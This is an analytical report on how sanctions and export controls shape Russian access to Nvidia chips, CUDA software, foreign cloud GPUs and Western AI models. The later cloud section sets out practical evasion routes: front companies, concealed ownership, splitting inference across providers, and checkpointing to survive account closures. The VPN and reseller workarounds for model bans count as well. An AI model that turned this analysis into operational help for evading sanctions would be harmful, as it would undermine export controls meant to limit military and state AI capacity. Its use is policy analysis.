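Some of the rise in Russian server prices has nothing to do with sanctions. Worldwide demand for AI chips has led to a shortage of ordinary computer memory, partly because the same companies also make the high-bandwidth memory used in accelerators. Lyubimov said that memory modules, which used to make up 20–25% of the cost of a server, had become five to seven times more expensive. That alone would make a server 1.8 to 2.5 times as expensive, which is consistent with his statement that average server prices had more than doubled since October 2025.

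Other estimates of the price increase vary widely. CNews reported in August 2026 that server prices had risen by a quarter in six months, before VAT. Alexei Korulin of Linx Cloud told Antipov that a server with 1,536 gigabytes of memory had become four to five times as expensive in a year, and that some solid-state drives cost ten times as much. The estimates probably differ because they cover different machines, as the shortage has much less effect on the price of a server with little memory. Prices were already rising in 2025, when, according to Fplus, Russian spending on servers rose 30% to 180 billion roubles while the number of servers stayed the same.

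The $450,000–500,000 that Lyubimov gave for the United States already reflects the shortage, so the shortage cannot explain why the same server costs twice as much in Russia. But comparing Russian prices in 2026 with those of 2024 greatly overstates the effect of the sanctions, because the increase also reflects the shortage.

The Russian government made the shortage worse earlier in 2026, when the Ministry of Industry and Trade removed SK Hynix and Samsung, the South Korean companies that make most of the world's computer memory, from the parallel-import list. CNews, citing Forbes, reported in October that the removal had caused a shortage of memory and other equipment, which affected data centres most. Importers can still bring in a removed brand's products, but they now need the brand's permission, which South Korean companies are unlikely to give because their government restricts exports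 to Russia.

The ministry presumably wanted to push buyers towards Russian and Chinese suppliers. The rule mainly hurts companies that assemble or repair servers in Russia and import memory separately. A finished Dell server should be less affected, since it carries Dell's brand whatever memory is inside.

The rule came just after Ukrainian drones had damaged several data centres, which now need replacement parts. According to CNews, a working group of the government's AI commission was considering how to relax it. The ministry could lift the rule with a single order, which it cannot do with the American controls.

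### Small Nvidia modules in drones and missiles

Ukraine's military intelligence agency keeps a public database of foreign parts from Russian weapons. TechSpot reports that the database includes an Nvidia Jetson Orin module from an S-71M "Monochrome" cruise missile, which investigators dated to March 2025. Ukraine has also found a Jetson Orin developer kit in a V2U, an attack drone with AI functions. In June 2025, it shot down an MS001, a variant of the Iranian-designed Shahed drone, that also contained a Jetson Orin.

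A Jetson is a small computer with an Nvidia GPU, made for robots, cameras and similar devices. It can recognise objects in video without a connection to a data centre, which is useful for a drone when the enemy is jamming its radio. It is also much easier to get than a server with H100s.

| | Jetson Orin module | Server with eight H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Size | fits in one hand | over 100 kilograms |
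| Price | hundreds of dollars to about $2,000 | about $260,000 in 2024 |
| Power | up to 60 watts | up to about 10,000 watts |
| Usual buyers | students, hobbyists, robotics firms | cloud providers, AI developers |
| AI-chip licence for countries such as Kazakhstan | no | yes |
| Use in Russia | guiding drones and missiles | training and running large models |

The difference in licensing comes from US performance thresholds. The fastest Jetson Orin has a total processing performance of about 1,100, below the 1,600 at which the AI-chip rules begin. Sending one to Russia is still illegal, but a shop almost anywhere else can sell it without a licence. Nvidia told TechSpot in 2025 that it would cut off any distributor that broke US export controls with these modules. That may deter large distributors, but they cannot track what every student or start-up does with the modules they buy.

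The modules add almost nothing to the compute Russia could use for large language models. They have little memory bandwidth and no fast links to one another, so hundreds of them would make a very poor cluster. Finding them in weapons is therefore weak evidence about whether Sber or Yandex can get H100s.

### Do the controls work?

Critics of the controls can point out that Russia got most of its known H100s two years after the ban. One exporter supplied them within months, at a normal price, and the US imposed sanctions only after the press had reported the trade. Other traders will be willing to do the same as long as the profit is large enough. Russia has also accumulated huge sums in rupees from selling oil to India, which gives it an unusual reason to buy there. David O'Sullivan, the EU's chief sanctions official, blamed that money, not Indian policy, for the growth of re-exports through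 India.

The argument that the controls work is that they limit how much hardware reaches Russia. In February 2025 Dobrynin reported that Chinese and Indian companies had become wary of selling to Russia for fear of being sanctioned themselves, and that grey imports through countries such as Kazakhstan were slow and small. Shreya's shipments seem to contradict his claim about India, but the US Treasury had blocked the company three months before he wrote. Dobrynin also reported that Nvidia refused to honour the warranty on chips that burned out in Russia. Russian owners therefore have to keep spare chips or accept that their clusters will shrink over time.

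The longer wait is the least serious of the problems the vendors describe, since four extra months are only about 9% of the time a leading chip typically stays in frontier training. The price matters much more, because $100 million would buy an American company at least 200 of the servers Lyubimov described, but a Russian company at most 100. And if Kodik is even roughly right about the numbers, many Russian buyers can't get the servers at any price they would accept.

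No one can know how much Nvidia hardware Russian companies would have bought without the ban. Nebius offers a rough comparison. It can buy Nvidia chips legally, and its machine in Iceland is faster than all five Russian machines on the Top500 combined. But Nebius can also raise money from Western investors and sell to Western customers, which a company in Moscow could not easily do during the war even if it could buy chips freely.

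The controls have probably kept Russia's AI compute several times smaller than it would otherwise be, though they failed badly in 2024. They work best against large clusters, because a cluster of 10,000 chips takes more than a thousand servers and hundreds of millions of dollars, and orders of that size are hard to hide from manufacturers and banks that are looking for them. They are much less effective against weapons, since a drone needs only one module.

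## Can Russian users go on running Nvidia's CUDA software?

Russian owners of Nvidia chips can keep running CUDA, and Nvidia probably has no way to stop them. The software is free, works without contacting Nvidia and is easy to copy. Since 2022 Russian companies have lost paid licences, repairs and the help of Nvidia's engineers, which makes their clusters harder to maintain and probably slower. Using CUDA also keeps them dependent on Nvidia, which will not sell to them.

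### From PyTorch down to the chip

Most AI developers rarely write CUDA code. They build models in a framework such as PyTorch, a free toolkit that Meta created. When a developer's program multiplies two large tables of numbers, PyTorch calls cuBLAS, one of Nvidia's CUDA libraries, which picks a routine tuned for the type of chip in use. The driver, which connects the operating system to the GPU, loads the routine onto the chip and starts it. Firmware, the chip's built-in software, manages its power and memory.

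| Layer | Who controls it | Licence | Needs Nvidia's servers to run? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch | PyTorch Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation | Open source | No |
| CUDA compiler and libraries | Nvidia | Free of charge, mostly closed code | No |
| Driver | Nvidia | Free of charge, partly open source since 2022 | No |
| Firmware | Nvidia | Closed; the chip accepts only versions Nvidia has signed | No |
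| Virtual GPU software (optional) | Nvidia | Paid | Only to get or renew licences |

A cluster with no internet connection can therefore train models for years on the software it already has. PyTorch also remains available in practice despite sanctions, because US export law exempts openly published code and anyone may copy it.

Nvidia's terms for CUDA and the driver are stricter. Under the *License Agreement for NVIDIA Software Development Kits v12.8*, as copied by ScanCode LicenseDB, users confirm that they are not in a country that US law bars from receiving the software. Nvidia may end the licence if it decides to stop providing CUDA in a country, and users must then destroy their copies. Nvidia's *EULA* for the later version 13.2 has the same section headings.

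A Russian company that runs CUDA on smuggled H100s almost certainly breaks Nvidia's license terms, which forbid any use that violates American export rules. But Nvidia would normally have to sue in California, and a company with no American assets could ignore the judgment.

### How Nvidia left

In March 2022, an Nvidia spokesperson said, "We are not selling into Russia." The sales halt covered all the company's products (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia is the latest tech titan to suspend its Russia business*). Nvidia kept its Moscow office open until the autumn. On 3 October, it announced that it was ceasing all activities in Russia because it could "no longer operate effectively there" (Lee, 2022, *Nvidia says it is ceasing all activities in Russia*).

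Nvidia's Russian office had more than 300 employees before the invasion and 240, mostly engineers, when it closed, according to Andreikovets in *Technical giant Nvidia will close its office in Russia*. Nvidia offered them jobs in other countries and compensated those who refused. Leave Russia, a database of foreign companies' exits, notes that some of these engineers developed software for the AI market. Russian customers lost specialists who spoke their language, though some who stayed in Russia may now work for those customers. Nvidia lost much less, since Russia accounted for only about 2% of its sales, according to Kholodnova in *The technology company "Nvidia" has finally left Russia*.

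In July 2022 Nvidia also stopped selling and renewing licences for its virtual GPU software, then called Grid, which lets several virtual machines share one card. A cloud-gaming server with two cards could serve eight players with Grid but only two without it, according to Andreikovets in *Nvidia no longer sells cloud gaming software licenses to Russian companies*. The article also warned of possible trouble for the supercomputers of Sber, Yandex and MTS.

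There is little sign that losing virtual GPU licences has hampered the training of large models in Russia, and little reason to expect it to, because such training uses whole cards. Owners can also split an A100 or H100 into as many as seven parts in hardware, and they don't need a virtual GPU licence to use those parts unless they assign them to separate virtual machines. The loss mainly affects cloud companies that rent out small shares of a card.

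The status of licences bought before July 2022 depends on their type. Under Nvidia's general software licence of May 2026, a subscription ends automatically when it expires, but the holder of a perpetual licence may keep using the last version for which it had support. If the older contracts had similar terms, some Russian companies may still have valid licences for old versions. However, Nvidia can terminate a contract when it thinks the law requires this.

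### Getting new versions

Nvidia doesn't seem to have announced a general ban on Russian downloads of its free software. On 23 October 2024, users in Russia and Belarus could not download drivers for Nvidia's GeForce gaming cards. Downloads still worked through a VPN, which hides the user's location, according to *Nvidia blocks access to video card driver updates* (Volokita, 2024). Access returned within a day, and *Users in Russia and Belarus Can Again Download Nvidia Drivers* (www1.ru, 2024) attributed the failure to a technical error. The quick return makes an error likely, but Nvidia may instead have imposed a block and then reversed it.

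In January 2025, a user on Nvidia's developer forum asked *Why can't I download the CUDA Toolkit 12.8 installer?* and suspected a geographical block. This is weak evidence about Russia because a server can refuse a download for many reasons.

There is better evidence that Russian companies get new versions without much trouble. Yandex Cloud's *NVIDIA driver update guide* tells customers how to update the driver and CUDA, why they should use driver version 535, and how to get around a problem with later versions. Nvidia released version 535 in mid-2023, more than half a year after it left Russia. The first CUDA version with full support for the H100 came out in October 2022, the month of the exit, so whoever runs the thousands of H100s that arrived in 2024 must also have obtained newer software.

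Russian users can get CUDA without going to Nvidia's website. PyTorch's usual installer fetches the CUDA libraries from a public Python repository that Nvidia does not run. Ubuntu, a common version of the Linux operating system, includes Nvidia's drivers in its software archive, and Yandex has long hosted a public copy of that archive. Nvidia's licence allows people to pass on the Linux parts of CUDA unmodified if the recipients also follow its terms. Even if Nvidia blocked every Russian IP address, one employee with a VPN could download a few gigabytes and copy them to all of a company's servers. The chip ban differs mainly in that every extra server has to cross a border.

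### What gets worse without support

Security fixes are the easiest kind of support to replace, because Nvidia puts most of them in new driver versions, which Russian owners can download. In 2024 Nvidia also fixed a flaw in its Container Toolkit, which gives isolated programs access to a GPU. The flaw could let one of those programs take over the whole server. The toolkit is open source, so the fix was public. Slow updating is most dangerous for cloud companies, because they run strangers' code on shared machines.

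Firmware is harder to get. Manufacturers such as Dell distribute much of it for their own servers, and customers who buy through an importer have no support contract with them. Russian engineers who find a fault cannot write a replacement, because the chip rejects firmware without Nvidia's digital signature. However, a working server usually keeps running on its old firmware.

Broken hardware is a more serious problem, because Russian owners have no working warranty. Meta reported that when it trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s in 2024, faults in the GPUs or their memory interrupted training 220 times in 54 days. At that rate, a cluster of 1,000 chips would have about 90 such faults a year, though many would need only a restart.

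The loss of support from Nvidia's engineers may explain most of the 20–30% drop in performance that an engineer described to T-invariant. CUDA runs just as fast without a support contract, but large clusters need careful tuning, especially of the network, and Nvidia's staff have seen far more of them than any Russian company has. A drop that large would lengthen the 35-day training run on 1,000 chips in the earlier example to 44 to 50 days. The 20–30% figure is one person's estimate, and the drop probably varies a lot between owners. Yandex, which has run large clusters for years, should lose less than a bank that has just bought its first cluster.

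Old copies of CUDA become less useful over time because new chips need new software. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, such as the B300, need at least version 12.8, released in January 2025. Nvidia also ends support for old chips. Version 13, released in August 2025, no longer supports the V100, so the V100s in Sber's first Christofari, like all V100s, have to stay on version 12. If Nvidia supports later chips for as long as it did the V100, about eight years, new versions will work on the A100 until about 2028 and on the H100 until about 2030.

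### Could Nvidia switch the chips off?

Nvidia says it could not disable its GPUs remotely. "NVIDIA GPUs do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors," it wrote in an August 2025 statement, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, arguing that hackers could exploit any such control. The company had a strong commercial reason to deny having one, because China's internet regulator had summoned it days earlier over suspected backdoors in Nvidia's H20 chips. Outsiders cannot fully check the denial because much of the firmware is closed.

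The denial is still believable. A GPU has no internet connection of its own and receives its instructions through the server, so Nvidia could not send a command to a GPU in a server disconnected from the internet. A secret switch would also be a serious risk for Nvidia, which would lose customers worldwide if even one researcher found it.

Nvidia could release a driver that refuses to run in Russia, but owners there would keep using the previous version. They would lose later fixes and support for newer chips, but everything they already had would continue to work. Nvidia has openly used software to limit a chip before. In 2021 it sold the RTX 3060, a gaming card, with a limiter that roughly halved its speed at mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum. The driver, the firmware and the chip checked one another to enforce the limit. Nvidia then accidentally released a driver without the limiter,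 and miners used that.

The virtual GPU licence is the closest thing Nvidia has to an off switch, because the driver sharply slows a virtual GPU that can't obtain one. But Nvidia already refused to renew licences for Russian customers in 2022, so it has little left to withdraw. It also warrants that, to its knowledge, its paid products contain no "disabling code" when the customer receives them.

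Nvidia has introduced software that can estimate a chip's location from the delay in its signals, according to The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*. Nvidia announced the monitoring service in December 2025, describing it as optional and unable to change how a GPU works. The service, now called Fleet Intelligence, relies on a small program that the owner installs on each server.

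On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies whose main business is renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. The service covered just over 100,000 GPUs at the time, a small share of the millions Nvidia has sold. The requirement could make smuggling harder by exposing, for example, a neocloud in Malaysia whose servers have gone missing. It does not affect a server already in Moscow, because the owner has no reason to install the program.

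Most of the chips known to be in Russia are also too old for the full Fleet Intelligence service. According to Nvidia's technical description, the service works with the H100's generation and later, which excludes the A100s at Yandex and Sber. Only Blackwell and newer chips support attestation, in which the GPU signs a message to prove that it is genuine and has not been tampered with.

The Chip Security Act would not give Nvidia a kill switch either. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which defends the bill, claims that it "explicitly forbids" kill switches. That is an overstatement, because the passage it quotes says only that the bill should not be read as requiring one. Nvidia could still add a kill switch to future chips voluntarily, but it has campaigned against the idea.

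### Why CUDA is hard to leave

A developer who uses only PyTorch's standard functions can move to another maker's chips by changing a few lines of code, if that maker has written good versions of those functions. Custom routines such as FlashAttention, which Tri Dao and colleagues published in 2022, are much harder to move. Almost every large language model now uses FlashAttention or something similar.

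Attention is the step in which a model compares each token of a text with the others. For a text of 8,192 tokens, this produces a table of 8,192 × 8,192 scores, or 67 million. At two bytes each, the scores take up 134 megabytes, and the model makes many such tables in every layer. An ordinary program writes the whole table to the GPU's main memory and then reads it back, which takes longer than the arithmetic. Each of the 132 processors in Nvidia's H100 GPU has its own much faster memory, but this holds only about 0.2 megabytes.

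FlashAttention divides the table into blocks small enough for this fast memory. A block of 128 × 128 scores takes up 0.03 megabytes. The processor calculates one block at a time, adds its contribution to a running result and discards the scores, so it never stores the full table. The answer is the same apart from rounding.

FlashAttention's mathematics works on any chip, but its code has to be written for a particular chip to run fast. The programmer has to choose a block size that fits the chip's fast memory, and time the loading of each block so that it arrives just as the previous calculation ends. Another maker's chip has different memory sizes and different instructions for loading and calculating. Even a new Nvidia chip can require a rewrite to get the most speed from it. The paper "FlashAttention-3" reports that the second version of FlashAttention reached only about 35% of the H100's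 peak speed, while the third, rewritten for that chip, reached up to 75%.

Makers of rival chips, including Huawei, have written their own versions of popular routines like this one. They will not do so for a routine that only Sber or Yandex uses, so that company would have to rewrite it, then check that it gives the same results and that a long training run stays stable. A company that only runs other people's open-weight models has far less to rewrite.

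Nvidia's licence also forbids users to reverse-engineer the code that CUDA's tools produce in order to translate it for other makers' chips. A Russian company could ignore that rule as easily as the others. But a Western company that might have built a good translation tool has to consider the risk that Nvidia will sue, which leaves Russian developers with fewer tools to use.

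## Can Russian organisations rent computing power abroad?

Russian organisations can still rent foreign chips, but mostly in small numbers. EU law has forbidden European companies to rent GPUs to them since November 2025, and the big American cloud companies stopped taking new Russian customers in 2022. Chinese providers face no such ban at home, but many depend on American chips and on banks that avoid Russian money. Rented capacity is also easier to lose than servers in Russia, because a cloud company can lock out a customer within minutes, while Nvidia probably cannot switch off a server in Moscow.

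### Why renting fell outside export law

Export controls apply when goods, software or technology cross a border. If a developer in Moscow rents an H100 in Frankfurt, the chip stays in Germany. The developer sends data and code to the chip over the internet and downloads the trained model.

BIS concluded in January 2009 that supplying computing capacity remotely was not an export, and reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A data centre could therefore legally rent out a chip to customers in a country to which shipping the same chip required a licence. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, complained in June 2026 that America's adversaries were "simply renting what they can't buy", according to IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026).

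BIS closed a small part of this gap in May 2025. Its *BIS Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) concerns countries in "Country Group D:5", which are under an American arms embargo and include Russia and China. A chip seller may need a licence if it knows that a cloud provider will use the chips to train models for a customer from one of these countries. But the law firm Crowell & Moring explains that the seller must also know that the model is for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. The guidance would therefore not cover a new version of Alice, Yandex's assistant.

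A much broader rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November 2026. Anyone sending advanced chips to an overseas data centre needs a licence if they know that it will provide "significant" computing power to companies from D:5 countries, including those whose ultimate parent is headquartered there. If a data centre takes on such customers later, its owner or operator needs the licence. Data centres that already had such customers must get one by 17 February 2027 to keep serving them.

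"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026). BIS uses TPP to measure AI chips. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the limit equals 758 H100s. Chervonenkis, the largest Russian cluster with a public chip count, is below the limit, at the equivalent of 502 H100s.

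A Russian company could therefore rent a cluster one and a half times as powerful as Chervonenkis without reaching the limit. At 40% utilisation, 758 H100s could train a model with 20 billion active parameters on 10 trillion tokens in about 46 days. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take the same chips more than ten years.

Russian organisations may not be able to avoid the limit by renting just under it at several sites. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS adds together the computing power of "linked data centres", which share resources and balance their workloads as one system. It is less clear whether BIS also adds together different customers' computing power. Wiley describes the limit as applying to computing power for "an entity", while Morrison Foerster describes it as applying to power for "companies". If BIS counts customers together, a Malaysian data centre with one big Chinese client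 could exceed the limit even without any Russian customers.

The rule exempts "commercial recommender systems", the programs that choose which products or posts to show people. Ozon and VK both use them, so they could in theory rent a large overseas cluster for that purpose. A provider would have trouble making sure they did not also use it to train a language model.

The rule also seems to leave a gap for data centres inside the United States. It covers exports and transfers within foreign countries, and moving a chip from a warehouse in Texas to a data centre in Virginia is neither. The Virginia data centre could apparently rent 1,000 H100s to a civilian Russian company that is not on any sanctions list without a BIS licence, which a data centre in Malaysia would need.

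The Remote Access Security Act would close that gap by giving BIS power over the access itself. According to Congress Docket's *Remote Access Security Act* (2025), the key definition covers a foreign person's use, through a network connection, of an item under US jurisdiction. The Office of Senator Dave McCormick's *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025) argues that a new law is needed because the 2018 export control law does not explicitly mention remote access. This may be why the November rule controls the chips that a data centre receives.

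The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026 and sent it to the Senate Banking Committee, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act* (2025). The Senate still had not passed it in mid-November. Chow's *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (2026) reported in July that Congress had moved three other export-control measures into the annual defence bill, but the Remote Access Security Act does not seem to have been added. Gottheimer's proposal, the Cloud Security Act, is much weaker because it would let cloud companies decide whether to report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department.

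### What the US Treasury forbids

Treasury sanctions cover services as well as goods, so they apply wherever the chip is. No American company may rent computing power to Sber, T-Bank or their subsidiaries. The Treasury can also fine a company that broke the rules by accident. This gives cloud companies a reason to refuse all Russian customers, because tracing a small customer's owners costs more than the account brings in.

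For Russian customers on no list, the main restriction is a determination that the Treasury's sanctions office issued on 12 June 2024. The text, in OFAC's *Publication of Russian Harmful Foreign Activities Sanctions Regulations Determination* (2024), forbids Americans to supply anyone in Russia with two groups of services:

1. IT consultancy and design.
2. IT support and cloud-based services for enterprise management software and for design and manufacturing software.

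The US ban took effect on 12 September 2024. OFAC said the aim was to disrupt the Russian defence industry's reliance on Western IT systems. A Russian factory that uses American software to plan production or design parts would lose access to it. Orrick (2024) notes that the ban applies to anyone in the United States, not only Americans.

The determination's cloud ban covers only those two kinds of software, although it is often described as a ban on cloud services in general. It does not cover renting a bare GPU server to train a language model. The ban on consultancy would still prevent an American provider's engineers from advising the customer on how to set up a large cluster.

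The determination has three exclusions. Americans may serve Russian companies that Americans own or control, and may help foreign owners close or sell a Russian business. They may also provide services for software that the Commerce Department would allow into Russia. According to JD Supra, this exception covers software that needs no export licence.

### The European and British bans

The EU goes much further. It adopted its 19th sanctions package on 23 October 2025, according to the European Commission's *EU adopts 19th package of sanctions against Russia* (2025). Crowell & Moring's *EU Adopts 19th Sanctions Package Against Russia* (2025) lists new bans on providing AI, high-performance computing and quantum computing services to the Russian government and Russian entities. AI services here means access to models or to platforms for training, fine-tuning (further training for a particular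 task) and inference. High-performance computing includes GPU-accelerated computing.

The ban covers almost everything an AI developer would want to rent. Crowell & Moring mentions no minimum size, so the ban presumably applies even to a single rented GPU. It also covers access to finished models, so Mistral, the French AI company, may no longer sell a Moscow retailer the use of its models, for example.

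The ban took effect on 25 November 2025, according to the law firm Ashurst. EU companies also need permission from their national authority before providing any service to the Russian government. Willkie, another law firm, says an EU company needs permission to provide AI or high-performance computing even to its own Russian subsidiary.

Until then, the EU's rules had been closer to the American ones. The EU banned IT consultancy in October 2022 and business-management and industrial-design software in December 2023. In February 2026 the Commission proposed adding cybersecurity services in the 20th package. The measures reported for the proposed 22nd package do not mention cloud computing, where the EU has little left to ban.

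EU law also binds the European subsidiaries of American companies. Amazon runs its European cloud through a company in Luxembourg, and Microsoft and Google run theirs through companies in Ireland. An American provider that could legally rent GPUs to a Russian company from Virginia would break EU law if it did so through its Irish subsidiary.

Britain banned the supply of IT consultancy and design services to Russia in December 2022, and the transfer of business-management and industrial-design software in April 2025. Neither ban explicitly covers the rental of computing power. In spring 2025, a British provider therefore had more freedom to deal with a Russian company that was not on the sanctions list than an EU provider has had since November 2025. It could not serve Sber, whose assets Britain froze in April 2022.

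### Who may rent from whom

The table applies these rules to customers in Russia who want to rent GPUs for civilian work.

| Customer | American provider | EU provider | Chinese provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanctioned bank, such as Sber | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed in China, but the provider's bank risks American penalties |
| Private company on no list | Unclear: bare computing power from US soil seems legal; advice and business software are forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed in China; American licence terms may restrict Nvidia chips |
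| University on no list | Unclear, for the same reasons | Forbidden | Allowed in China; American licence terms may restrict Nvidia chips |
| Individual on no list | Mostly allowed, except advice and business software | Mostly allowed, because the ban covers organisations | Allowed |

Universities are in a worse position than the table shows, because governments have sanctioned several of the strongest technical universities for working with the arms industry. In August 2022, the US Treasury imposed blocking sanctions on Skoltech, a graduate university near Moscow founded with help from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

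### How the American clouds left

The three largest American cloud companies stopped taking new Russian business in March 2022. Microsoft suspended new sales on 4 March, Amazon closed its cloud to new customers from Russia and Belarus on 8 March, and Google did the same for Russia on 10 March. At the time, the law required this only for customers on sanctions lists.

Existing customers in Russia could mostly keep using foreign cloud services. Amazon, which had no data centres in Russia, said its biggest customers there were foreign companies with Russian development teams. Many of those teams soon moved abroad.

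In March 2024, Microsoft cut off many of its remaining Russian business customers to comply with the EU's December 2023 software ban. It told them through Softline, a Russian reseller, that they would lose more than 50 cloud products, including parts of its Azure cloud and Power BI, a program for analysing business data. The cutoff date was first 20 March, then the end of the month.

European hosting companies left too. The German company Hetzner, which was popular with Russian developers for its low prices, ended its contracts with Russian customers at the end of January 2024.

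Russian cloud providers gained business from foreign ones. Yandex Cloud's revenue reached 27.6 billion roubles in 2025, 39% more than the year before and 3.5 times as much as in 2022, according to company figures reported by BTW Media. Inflation and the AI boom explain some of that growth, but at least one customer, the video surveillance firm Ivideon, moved its main systems from a foreign cloud, according to Yandex Cloud's published customer stories. Russian providers do not fully replace foreign clouds for AI work. Yandex Cloud's customers start with a quota of zero GPUs and have to ask for more, and the size of the clusters they can rent depends on availability.

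### China, Kazakhstan and the Gulf

Cloud companies do not usually publish their sales by customer nationality, so it is hard to estimate how much computing power Russian organisations rent in countries that have not sanctioned Russia. Providers' incentives give some idea of where large rentals are likely.

Chinese clouds such as Alibaba's and Tencent's are the obvious choice, since Chinese law does not stop them from serving even Sber. But Chinese AI companies are short of good chips and compete for the same capacity. A January 2026 US rule in the Federal Register also requires Chinese buyers of newly licensed Nvidia chips to check their customers and prevent remote access by prohibited parties. The rule does not apply to Huawei's chips or to Nvidia chips that reached China earlier, so a Russian customer would probably get one of those.

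Many Chinese companies use Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, rents computing power to them from data centres in Malaysia and other countries. American officials began investigating it in 2024 on suspicion of diverting chips to China, and Nvidia stopped selling to it in June 2025, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI technology* (2026). The case does not involve Russian customers, but it shows that a little-known intermediary could acquire a large stock of the newest chips before the authorities acted.

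Kazakhstan is conveniently close to Russia, and many businesses there work in Russian. The new American limit would hardly restrict it. Its two listed machines together have 864 H200s, which have the same TPP as H100s, and neither machine reaches 758 chips. If BIS treats them as separate data centres, Kazakhstan could rent both entirely to Russian companies without crossing the limit. But the chips would have needed an American licence to enter the country, and BIS can set conditions on who uses them. Kazakhstan would also risk its future supply of chips for fairly little rent.

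Large Gulf providers have even more reason to refuse Russian customers, because they could lose access to American chips. In November 2025 the United States allowed G42 of Abu Dhabi and Humain of Saudi Arabia each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, on condition that they met security and reporting requirements. Neither company is likely to risk that access by renting a cluster to Sber, though a smaller Gulf provider with a few hundred chips might rent to it.

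A Russian company could also try to open its own cloud abroad. Yandex Cloud already signs contracts with foreign customers through Iron Hive in Belgrade and Direct Cursus Technology in Dubai, BTW Media reports. This is ordinary international business, not evidence that either company obtains chips for use in Russia. Neither could easily buy advanced chips for its own cloud, because BIS has confirmed that its licence requirement for subsidiaries of Russian companies still applies worldwide, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

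Online marketplaces are easier for small jobs. On Vast.ai, an American site, GPU owners rent out their hardware by the hour, often one to eight GPUs at a time, and customers can pay in cryptocurrency. A Russian student or start-up could use such a site to fine-tune a small open-weight model. The machines belong to different owners and have no fast network between them, so renting hundreds would not produce a useful cluster.

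### Paying for a training run and hiding it

A Russian company that trains one large model a year would save a lot of money by renting chips instead of buying them. Renting 1,000 H100s for 35 days (840,000 chip-hours) would cost about $2.1 million at $2.50 per chip-hour, a fairly typical price in 2025. Buying them would cost about $34 million at their release price, before servers and networking. The saving would still be large even if rents have doubled since 2025.

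A Russian organisation still has to pay the foreign provider. Visa and Mastercard stopped Russian-issued cards from working abroad in March 2022. An individual can get around this with a Kazakh card or cryptocurrency, but a provider that rents out 1,000 chips will normally want a contract and a bank transfer.

Paying a foreign cloud provider can be a problem even if neither the customer nor the provider is on a sanctions list. Davis Polk's *United States expands secondary sanctions and other restrictions on Russia* notes that the US Treasury has blocked most Russian banks. If Yandex paid a Chinese cloud provider from an account at one of them, the Chinese bank receiving the money would risk secondary sanctions. Morrison Foerster's *The United States Imposes New Sanctions* (2024) adds that foreign banks do not face this risk for transactions that Americans could legally make, such as some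 payments for food, medicine or telecommunications. GPU rental does not clearly belong to any of those categories.

A Russian organisation must next get past the identity check. If the check is simple, a front company in Dubai or Bishkek with a local director would pass. The November 2026 rule requires data centres to look for direct and indirect Russian ownership, which is harder to hide. But they would find none if a friendly non-Russian businessman owned the company outright, and the provider would then have to notice where the company's instructions and money came from.

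A large training run is difficult to disguise. The customer has to reserve hundreds of matching chips on one fast network, usually weeks or months ahead, and then run them near full load for weeks. A training cluster exchanges huge amounts of data internally and very little with the outside, whereas a cluster that serves users has constant internet traffic that falls at night. A provider can see this pattern without reading the customer's data, but it would still not know who the customer really was.

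Splitting a training run among many small accounts would avoid attention but make it impractically slow. Inference is much easier to hide. A service that needs 300 chips could rent eight from each of several dozen providers and lose only a small part of its capacity if one provider closed its account.

The danger of being cut off is greater for training. A provider that discovers a Russian customer after a month can stop the run and keep the unfinished model. The customer can reduce the loss by regularly downloading a copy of the model's state, which takes about 45 minutes for a model with 200 billion parameters on a 10-gigabit-per-second line. The customer would then need another cluster to continue training.

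Russian law also limits the use of foreign clouds. Companies must store Russian citizens' personal data in Russia, so a bank cannot simply send its customer records to a Chinese cloud to train a model. A presidential order of March 2022 pushed organisations that run critical infrastructure away from foreign software and services, and since February 2024 only companies on a state register may provide hosting in Russia, according to BTW Media. These rules matter less for a developer training a model on public web pages.

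Renting foreign chips could usefully increase a small Russian laboratory's computing power, and perhaps give Yandex access to a few hundred more H100s. It is a poor replacement for owning clusters of thousands of chips, particularly for Sber. A cloud company in a country friendly to Russia could change this if it were willing to lose access to American hardware, but it would soon have trouble replacing its chips.

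### Using foreign AI models despite the bans

A Russian company that only wants to use a good model can buy access to one instead of renting chips, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not offer theirs in Russia. In July 2024, OpenAI tightened its blocking of programs that connect from unsupported countries. In September 2025, Anthropic extended its ban to companies anywhere that are more than 50% owned from unsupported regions such as Russia and China, so a Russian company's Dubai subsidiary cannot legitimately use Claude either.

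Russians use these models anyway. In a 2025 survey by the state pollster VTsIOM, respondents named ChatGPT more often than any other AI service, including those from Yandex and the Chinese company DeepSeek. A user needs only a VPN and either a foreign phone number or an account bought from someone else. Russian resellers such as ProxyAPI and VseGPT take payment in roubles and forward customers' requests to the American companies.

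DeepSeek openly accepts Russian users. Microsoft estimated in January 2026 that DeepSeek had a little over 40% of the Russian market. That could be too high, because location-based estimates tend to miss people in Russia who use ChatGPT through a VPN and so appear to be elsewhere.

Even Russian military hackers have gained access to American AI services. In February 2024 OpenAI and Microsoft announced that they had closed accounts belonging to Forest Blizzard, a hacking group within the GRU, which had used OpenAI's models to research satellite communications and radar. The companies could not know how many other accounts they had missed.

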